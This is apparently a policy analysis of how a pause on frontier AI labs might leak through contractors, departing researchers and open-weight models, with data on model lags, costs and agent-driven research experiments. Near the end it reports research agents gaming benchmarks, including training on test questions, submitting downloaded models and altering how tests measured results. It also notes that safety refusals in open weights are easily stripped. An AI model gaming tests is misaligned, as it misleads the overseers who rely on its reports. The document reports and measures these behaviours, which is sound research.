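*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two further loopholes. Models that a lab has released to customers could do AI research whose results return to the lab, and the lab could use other companies' models for its own research. Lifland argues that auditors need a full inventory of a lab's computing power as well as records of how the lab uses it, because the lab could otherwise do forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about.

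These measures would work better on data than on ideas. A data purchase leaves contracts, invoices and files that an auditor can find. But a contractor that discovers a better way to train models can publish the method or sell it as software, and a ban on AI-generated data would not cover either. The ban would also be hard to enforce because so many people now use AI in work they sell as their own.

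A lab's gain from buying data would depend on the kind of pause. A lab that could not train at all could only store the data, but one that could still use 5% of its computing power to improve its models, as in one of AI Futures' options, could use the data to improve them more with the same computing power. A contractor could also stockpile data during the pause and sell it to the lab later, so the ban would need to continue for some time after the pause.

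Export law shows how a pause could bind contractors as well as labs. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids Americans to perform any contract, service or employment that they know may assist certain activities, such as making chemical weapons. A pause could similarly forbid outside firms of any size to do AI-driven research for a paused lab. It could also adopt the standard of knowledge in Treasury's investment rules, which treat investors as knowing what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have told them, so they cannot protect themselves by failing to ask.

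Even if a ban were perfectly enforced, contractors would keep their staff and equipment. Some would presumably offer both to unpaused developers after losing the labs as customers. That work would count as displacement, although the paused labs would not benefit from it directly.

### Staff who leave

The same export rule can also apply to Americans after they change jobs, but only in some cases. In October 2022 BIS extended it to Americans who helped China's most advanced chip factories, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The current rule is narrower, exempting Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority. A freelancer may therefore need a licence to do the same work for one client but not for another. The rule also doesn't cover clerical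 work, published information or the results of fundamental research.

The export rule is a poor model for a frontier-only pause. It covers an activity that the government wants no American to assist without a licence, whereas a frontier-only pause would leave the same research legal at a start-up. A researcher who moved there would break no rule unless Congress also restricted individuals. Such a law would bar former lab employees from work that their new colleagues could do freely, and it would face challenges over freedom to work and freedom of speech.

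A restriction on executives would be easier to defend. Under Treasury's investment rules, an American with authority at a foreign company may not direct a deal that Americans could not make themselves. Executives can comply by taking no part in the decision, the documents or the negotiations. A pause could likewise bar a lab's executives from directing research at an outside firm, but this restriction would still let ordinary researchers move there.

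Employment contracts would not stop many departing staff from continuing their work elsewhere. California, home to most of the leading American labs, voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. British courts will enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff away from rivals for up to a year. Trade-secret law forbids departing staff to take code or confidential documents, but it lets them use their general skills.

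The number of researchers who would leave a paused lab is very hard to predict. The lab could keep paying them, many own shares in it, and more than a thousand employees of frontier labs have signed a statement asking for the means to slow down. Others joined to build the most capable models, and a long pause would give them little reason to stay. Some researchers would leave even without a pause, as happened when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023.

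People who left would also need time and money to rebuild what they left behind. Anthropic took about three years to release Claude 3 Opus, its first model to match or beat its competitors' best. Elon Musk's xAI caught up in less than two years, but only after building one of the world's largest AI computing clusters. AI agents can now do much of the engineering that occupied those companies' early staff, so a new firm might move faster, but it would still need chips.

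### Stem cells and gain-of-function research

In two cases in biology, the US government restricted a line of research that scientists could try to continue elsewhere. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Cambridge, England, that year.

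In *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), Aaron Levine found that American stem-cell researchers were getting more job offers from abroad than biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. This is weak evidence that many left, since people turn offers down, and a fast-growing field would have attracted foreign recruiters even without the restriction.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured research output instead. It used citations to follow the work that built on earlier discoveries, and compared American with foreign output before and after the policy. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite American universities, and Americans working with foreign partners, drove the recovery. Many scientists apparently found other money or new collaborators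 without emigrating. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research.

The study cannot provide a leakage rate for AI. American output could fall relative to foreign output because Americans did less, foreigners did more, or both. Only a foreign increase caused by the policy would count as leakage abroad.

The second case provides even less evidence. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. About 20 projects were affected, and the National Institutes of Health let roughly half of them resume before the pause ended. No published study seems to have tracked whether the scientists moved, and with so few projects, counting those who did would reveal little.

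Both policies withheld public money but left privately funded work legal. A frontier-only pause would forbid work that companies pay for themselves, so a researcher would have to move to an exempt employer to continue, and finding another funder would not be enough. An AI researcher who moved might need thousands of chips, whereas a stem-cell scientist needed a grant and a laboratory. In other ways moving would be much easier, because investors compete hard for AI researchers and an exempt employer may be in the same city. A later study would struggle to measure this movement by counting papers, as Furman and colleagues did, because AI companies keep much of their best work secret.

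## How good are open-weight models as AI researchers?

A researcher who moved from a paused lab to an exempt start-up would lose access to the lab's internal models and need another research agent. The start-up could rent a closed model, which is kept on its developer's servers, but the developer could change the terms or withdraw it. Open-weight models would remain available whatever the labs or the government did, so unpaused developers could rely on having a research agent at least as capable as the best of them.

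### The strongest open-weight models in late 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy, and its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, followed with GLM-5.3 in August, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

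Moonshot AI then improved K3 itself and released the weights of the new version, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the same model with much more post-training (the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning).

K3.1 Pro now leads the open-weight models on general tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the October launch, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. K3.1 Pro had also passed models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By 4 December, however, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models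 on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. It is weaker than K3.1 Pro but much smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters.

### How far they trail the best closed models

The usual way to measure capability lag is to find the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score and count the time between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another month had passed without a better open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368 by then.

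| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 months at release |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 months at release, 3.1 by 3 December |
| Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 5.8 months at release |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best models since January 2026, as of May | 4 months on average |
| Length of task completed | Trend as of September 2026 | 4.4 months |
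| UK tests of single hacking skills | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| UK tests of long cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models released since January 2026 lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the average gap.

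Those 8 points are a bigger gap than "four months" suggests. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The counting method probably explains part of the difference. The first closed model to pass a given score usually passes it by a few points, so an open-weight model that reaches that score is counted as matching a model that is somewhat better.

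A lag in months also does not measure how much better the best closed model is today, as yaroslavvb points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching a GPT-5.4 score from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The general lag has not been shrinking steadily either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates of the lag, which were about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

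### Long tasks and government tests

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. In this fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). At that ratio, when the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can do one of about seven hours.

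Mozilla estimates a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection extends far beyond the available data, which cover only a short period because agents have only recently managed tasks of this length. Mozilla is also a long-standing advocate of open software.

Government testers have concentrated on hacking, which differs from AI research, but some of their tests also require an agent to plan, try things and recover from mistakes over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from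 nearly seven months earlier. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack than a second-tier closed model that was seven months older.

AISI treats the result on the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An inability to sustain long plans would matter much more for AI research.

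UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, ran the same 32-step test on Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

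The institutes also asked K3 to write programs that exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

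### Why the estimates disagree

How far open-weight models appear to lag depends on the benchmark. Weaker models look close to the best ones on a test where the best score near full marks, and a very hard test can show a large gap that matters little for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark is tied to the period when it was designed, so no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over several years.

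Training can also affect the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas of work at once, some of which probably resemble popular benchmarks. Such training can raise a model's scores by more than it improves the model's work on unfamiliar problems, even if the developer never trains on the test questions. Closed developers do this too, so it narrows the measured gap only if open-weight developers rely on it more. The larger gaps on AISI's own long tests fit that explanation but do not prove it.

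Distillation could have a similar effect, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers learns most about the kinds of question its developer asked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, which would leave few good answers to copy. Most questions about machine learning are not blocked in this way, so K3 may lag less on AI research than on hacking.

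Moonshot has since released the weights of K3.1 Pro, after cutting hacking data from its training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This makes hacking scores even less informative about research ability, because a poor score on a future government cyber test could reflect that decision rather than a general weakness.

All these comparisons use models the public can access. Frontier labs often use a new model internally before releasing it, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab has a model for two months before release, an outsider three months behind the public frontier is five months behind the lab's own research agents. Nobody outside the labs can measure this extra lag reliably.

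### Evidence on research work itself

Of the measures with a published lag, task length is the most relevant to AI-driven research. A research agent has to keep working for hours, write code that runs, notice when a result looks wrong and change its plan. General indices give a lot of weight to factual knowledge and short questions, which matter less. But the 4.4-month estimate comes from one fit, and most of METR's tasks have clearer goals than real research.

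Benchmarks in which an agent has to train or improve an AI model, such as METR's RE-Bench, would be a better guide. None of the lags in the table comes from such a benchmark, so any claim about how far open-weight models trail as AI researchers is partly inferred from other kinds of tasks.

The most relevant evidence on K3.1 Pro comes from its developer, Moonshot AI. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line tasks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These results put K3.1 Pro close to parity with frontier labs' models on bounded engineering tasks. On Moonshot's internal test of longer coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 56.0% for K3.

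Moonshot also describes a long experiment in which K3.1 Pro built a simulated human body and trained a controller to make it walk. Over 167 assignments and 420 reviews, the model studied its results, diagnosed problems and revised the controller. At first the figure collapsed within seconds, and by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the rewards did not fix the arm movements, K3.1 Pro switched to running separate tests of how the simulator behaved. This is recognisably research, and it involved reinforcement learning, though not on a language model. But it is a single example that Moonshot chose to publish, and the company does not report how a closed model did on the same task.

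### What downloaded weights allow

An outside developer can train a downloaded model further. For example, a start-up could give it thousands of practice problems in tuning training recipes and reward it when a change worked, which might narrow the lag on that kind of research. Some companies with closed models let customers adapt them, but only by methods and for purposes the companies allow.

The developer can also run as many copies as its hardware supports, without needing anyone else's permission or facing a provider's rate limits. It can remove the model's refusals, which AISI notes is often easy for anyone with the weights. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro under its own licence, but a licence is hard to enforce on a user nobody can see. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Chinese military researchers who allegedly used one of Meta's models although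 its licence forbade this.

Such control proved useful this summer, when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

A hosted service usually keeps records of what its customers do, and a regulator could demand them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the original developer of an open-weight model cannot observe or trace how people use it. Several of them work at Z.ai, which releases such models. They also stress that nobody can reverse a release. If Moonshot deleted K3.1 Pro, existing copies would still work, and people could keep sharing them.

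The weights are only part of what a frontier lab has. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. An outside group can modify K3.1 Pro but cannot rebuild it, and would have to work out for itself much of what Moonshot learned in making the model. It would also need a harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and a place to run code. Good harnesses are free, but the labs have built private ones around their own research.

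### What it costs to run one

Downloading a model is much easier than using it. Commey (2026) separates the two in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, with Kimi K3 as an example: people who download it don't have effective access until they also have the hardware to run it.

Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory, which would barely fit on 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The agents also need memory for the text they are working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight. Six servers, with 48 chips, would provide 3.84 terabytes and leave about 1 terabyte for that text.

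At $2 an hour for each chip, the price assumed earlier for training costs, the cluster would cost:

- 48 × $2 = $96 an hour
- $96 × 24 = about $2,300 a day
- $2,300 × 365 = about $840,000 a year

A start-up with $20 million a year could easily afford this. Most university groups could afford it for a few weeks but not all year, and an individual probably could not afford it for more than a day or two. Ergo would need only about 16 H100s at the same precision, which would cost $32 an hour.

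Renting access by the token is cheaper for light use. Artificial Analysis lists K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cluster's daily cost of $2,300 would buy 230 million output tokens, ignoring the charge for input. To match that, the cluster would have to produce about 2,700 tokens a second all day, or roughly the output of 100 agents writing 25 tokens a second each. A small team would save money by renting, though the company hosting the model could keep records of its work. The team would not depend on Moonshot, because other companies can host an open-weight model too.

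Training a model further takes more hardware than running it. The standard method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter, because it keeps the parameter's gradient and running averages as well as its value. For K3.1 Pro that comes to 45 terabytes, which requires 560 H100s costing a total of $1,120 an hour. A cheaper method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. This takes little more memory than running the model, but it may teach the model less. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise. People with a single consumer chip have to use smaller models. Epoch found in 2025 that such models could match the frontier within a year or less.

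### Is a model some months behind good enough?

The best open-weight models are now roughly as good as the models that frontier labs used to automate much of their research. If the best open-weight model is seven months behind, which is at the pessimistic end of recent estimates, it is about as good as the closed models of May 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro matches a model from the beginning of September. By then, OpenAI's research agents were already doing more than three workdays of work for each human workday. The labs may have used unreleased models for some of this work, so open-weight models may not match the models they used as closely as these dates suggest.

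Open-weight models have also done hard technical work over many steps. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The main argument against relying on a model somewhat behind the frontier is that small differences in reliability compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 98%, it will do so only 13% of the time.

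Kimi K3's results on the 32-step attack show how large this effect can be. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it about 65% of the time. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, K3 would be passing each step about 93% of the time and the best closed models 98.7%. A difference of about six percentage points per step would then be enough to explain a sixfold difference in completed attacks. Real attacks have a few hard steps and many easy ones, so these figures are only illustrative.

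Repeated attempts can make up for much of this gap when success is easy to recognise. Much of AI research has a clear test of success, such as whether new code trains the same model faster. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time, which is about what the best closed models achieve in a single attempt. AISI estimated that a run of this length cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, would cost about $460, less than a day of an engineer's time.

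Repeated attempts help much less when a mistake is hard to see. An agent might let test questions into the training data and report a false improvement, and later experiments would build on it. Ten attempts would produce more such results for someone to check. Frontier labs have the same problem, since OpenAI's agents still fail most complex coding tasks on its inference software, but the labs have many more experienced people to catch the errors.

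The best open-weight models are therefore probably good enough to keep the acceleration loop going on problems with measurable results, if skilled people check the work and choose the direction. They would be much less useful to a group that wanted to leave them running unsupervised for weeks. This limitation would affect small teams most, because they have the fewest people to supervise the agents and would benefit most from agents that could work on their own.

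## What has AI-driven research achieved on small budgets?

AI agents using between one and a few dozen chips have made small models train faster and score higher on tests, and some of the best results came from open-weight agents. Almost all the gains came from tuning and combining methods that people had already published. Only a few experiments have checked whether such gains hold for larger models, and their results are mixed.

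### Tuning a small model overnight

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a program that lets an agent do research on a single chip (Karpathy, 2026). The agent may edit one file, which contains the model's design, its training settings and its optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters). It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts unfamiliar text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise, then tries another. One H100 chip can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

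Karpathy left a private version running for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. At the public version's pace, 700 experiments would take 58 hours on one H100 and cost about $120 at $2 an hour.

Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with twice as many layers. The test was how long eight H100s took to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's training project, shows that time falling 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Over the previous five weeks, people had cut it from 3.04 hours to 2.02, partly by finding a better dataset. The agent saved less time than they did, but it started from their improved version and took two days.

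Karpathy's instructions suggest running the loop with Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both of which rely on closed models. There is some evidence that much smaller models can do parts of the job. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports training models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to fit on one chip, on automatically generated research tasks. Given Karpathy's training script, these models consistently proposed better settings on the first attempt. That is an easier test than finding 20 improvements in a row, because the first improvement is usually the easiest to find.

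### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. A separate track counts training steps instead of minutes. It fixes the model and data, so contestants can change only the optimiser and a few related settings.

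Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for automated research, set two closed agents to work on the step-counting track for two weeks. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, which are H100s with more memory. At $2 an hour, that would cost $28,000. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, while the best human result was 2,990. The agents could read other contestants' public submissions, and staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

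A follow-up experiment is the best available test of open-weight models on this kind of research. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s and without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and by then the human record was 2,600. Each model's best run gave these results:

| Model | Weights | Days | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
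|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 8.7 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 2.9 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3.6 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 6.1 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 1.8 | 3,150 | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 1.1 | 3,205 | 12% |

Kimi K3 did better than every OpenAI model in the experiment. It also matched the number of steps that Opus 4.7 had reached in May with internet access and human help. K3's run used about 690 chip-hours, which would cost around $1,400 at $2 an hour. A small start-up could afford that, though the figure excludes the cost of running K3 itself and of the other attempts, which Prime Intellect abandoned after a day.

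The table's ranking is uncertain. Two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, so the 10-step gap between K3 and Opus 5 is too small to rank them. Fable 5's lead of about 200 steps over K3 is too large to dismiss as chance, but Fable 5's run lasted more than twice as long. K3's training data may also have included some of the winning ideas, since contestants publish them.

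In July, METR (2026) examined whether agents were cheaper than people. It ran six closed-model agents on the main speedrun, starting from a recent record of about 86 seconds. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. The best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,000, which would buy an improvement of about 1.2% from either. Beyond that, people were better value. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

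METR's agents had to improve on a recipe that dozens of people had already optimised, while Prime Intellect's August runs began well short of the human record, with many easy gains still available. Together, the results suggest that agents are good value for catching up with known techniques but much less so for improving on them. METR's harness was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper harness would have produced a much larger speedup.

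### One run, step by step

The speedrun covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training. Each agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained and has ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the model's score on a given test. The agent can use the internet, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

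In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs:

1. The agent wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked its time limit and its chip, and tried the untrained model on 20 problems. The model solved none.
2. It searched the web for a public set of programming exercises with solutions. It wrote a training script and a filter to remove any exercise that matched a test question.
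3. It started training on 203,178 examples, twice over. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the run was 38% complete, with nine hours to go, and it timed out.
4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained on them once. This run finished.
5. The test software then refused to load the new model. The agent worked out that Gemma, which also handles images, needed an extra configuration file, and downloaded it. The model solved 28.7% of the problems.
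6. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, twice over. The score rose to 37.3%, and it handed in that model.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude fees, plus less than $30 for the chip. The developers' post-trained versions of the four models in the benchmark average 71.5% on HumanEval. The agent's worst mistake was spending more than half its time in step 3 on a run that needed nearly 15 hours. An engineer watching the progress bar would have stopped that run within minutes. But the agent recovered and fixed an obscure software problem without help.

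Kimi K3's speedrun records include an example of more thoughtful work. Muon, the optimiser in the starting recipe, adjusts each update so that it changes the model by about the same amount in every direction. K3 calculated that the quick approximation Muon uses for this left some directions at 68% of the intended size and others at 113%. It searched for better coefficients on a toy problem and found some that stayed within 2% of the intended size. When it tried them in real training, the trained model was slightly worse, so K3 dropped the idea. Prime Intellect found that the models mostly had the same ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and returning to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed.

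### Open-weight agents and post-training

Open-weight agents did badly on PostTrainBench at first. The benchmark's overall score is an average over seven tests and four small models. The base models score 7.5, and their developers' post-trained versions score 51.1. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2, and the best open-weight agent, GLM-5, scored 13.9. That was lower than the 18.1 the base models scored when they were shown a few worked examples, with no further training.

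By November, open-weight agents scored higher than the best closed agents had in March. *TrainExplorer* (2026), mainly by researchers at Chinese universities and Alibaba, reports scores of 32.0 for Kimi K3 and 31.7 for GLM-5.2 in a standard harness, compared with 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The researchers then built their own harness, which gives GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 papers on training methods and makes it change only one component at a time. This raised GLM-5.2's score to 39.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol's, although GPT-5.6 Sol might also have improved with the same harness. Running all 28 combinations of model and test takes a total of 280 hours on one H100, so a university group could run this experiment for less than $1,000 in chip rental.

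Another group got further with Kimi K3. In *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), several copies of it ran experiments while others reviewed the evidence, with one H100 and 12 hours. The agents raised a single 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 28.1 to 54.5, closing more than two thirds of the gap to the developer's own version, which scored 66.5. (This is a simple average, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.) The group also ran the system on a 35-billion-parameter model with eight H20s, weaker Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. The resulting model scored higher than the developer's version on a coding test (41.2% to 37.4%) but lower on competition mathematics (73.3% to 83.3%).

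These comparisons favor the agents because the agents trained a separate model for each test, whereas a developer has to make one model good at everything. A start-up that needs a better research agent falls between these two cases. It can ignore poetry and medical advice, but it still needs a model that can code, plan and interpret results.

Cheating is also a problem. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on test questions and downloading finished models to submit as their own. When Du and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in the standard Codex harness, 32.9% of its submissions broke the rules, most often by changing how the test measured the model. In the Claude Code harness, 8.2% did. Du and colleagues' own system, which restricts what the agents can do, had no recorded violations. Small groups can therefore prevent much of the cheating with better software.

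The Chinese developer MiniMax described M2.7, released in March, as its first model to take a deep part in its own development. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) repeated the company's estimate that the model did 30% to 50% of the work in some research settings. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* explains that this refers to the daily work of reinforcement learning. Once people have defined an experiment, the model reads the logs, diagnoses problems, fixes code and adjusts settings. In a separate experiment, M2.7 spent 100 rounds modifying one of the company's programming harnesses and raised scores on in-house tests by 30%. Raschka notes that the company gives too little detail for anyone to reproduce either figure. MiniMax has far more resources than the university groups above, but a pause on American labs would leave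 it free to continue.

### Tuning known methods and finding new ones

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was little more than AutoML, a family of methods for tuning models automatically that large companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that older systems could not write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up online. These abilities let agents try a much wider range of changes than older systems could, but so far agents have mostly applied other people's ideas.

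Prime Intellect tested this directly in May. In one set of runs, the agents could use only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting recipe. In the unrestricted runs, Claude's record relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude found it only because staff restarted the agent, which then checked for new submissions. None of the 153 later runs produced a fundamentally new method either. Prime Intellect does not know whether the lack of new methods is a limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards many small improvements. Cutting off internet access seemed to make the models slightly more creative.

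AI agents can make a lot of progress without new ideas, because people also rely heavily on borrowed ones. METR sorted the speedrun's records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented during the contest another 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas account for only about a seventh of the total speedup. The official records credit AI agents with four of the 77 improvements, and METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate, much like recent human entries. One of those agents noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human had spotted.

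But someone had to invent the imported ideas first. The early speedrun records mostly used published research, but by 2025 and early 2026 a third of the records depended on something new. Unpaused developers could probably make fast progress for a while by having agents try everything in the literature. After that, they would need people, or better agents, to supply new ideas. When they reached that point would depend partly on how much useful research remained untried, which no one has measured.

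### Do the gains survive on larger models?

Karpathy's 20 changes are the clearest case of an agent's discoveries carrying over to a larger model. In nanochat, a model with twice the layers is also twice as wide, so it has about eight times as many parameters, trains on about eight times as much text, and therefore needs roughly 64 times as much computation. The larger model was still tiny compared with leading models. A nanochat run in January took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, while leading models now take 10²⁷, about 23 million times as many.

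For some settings, the change that helps at small scale is the opposite of the one that helps at larger scale. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet ran 75 experiments on Karpathy's task with one H100 and kept seven improvements. The first was halving the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which fit nearly twice as many updates into five minutes. But when people working on nanochat moved from 12 layers to 26, they found that a batch of about 1,049,000 tokens worked better for the larger model. An agent's best setting for a five-minute run could therefore be the wrong choice for a longer one.

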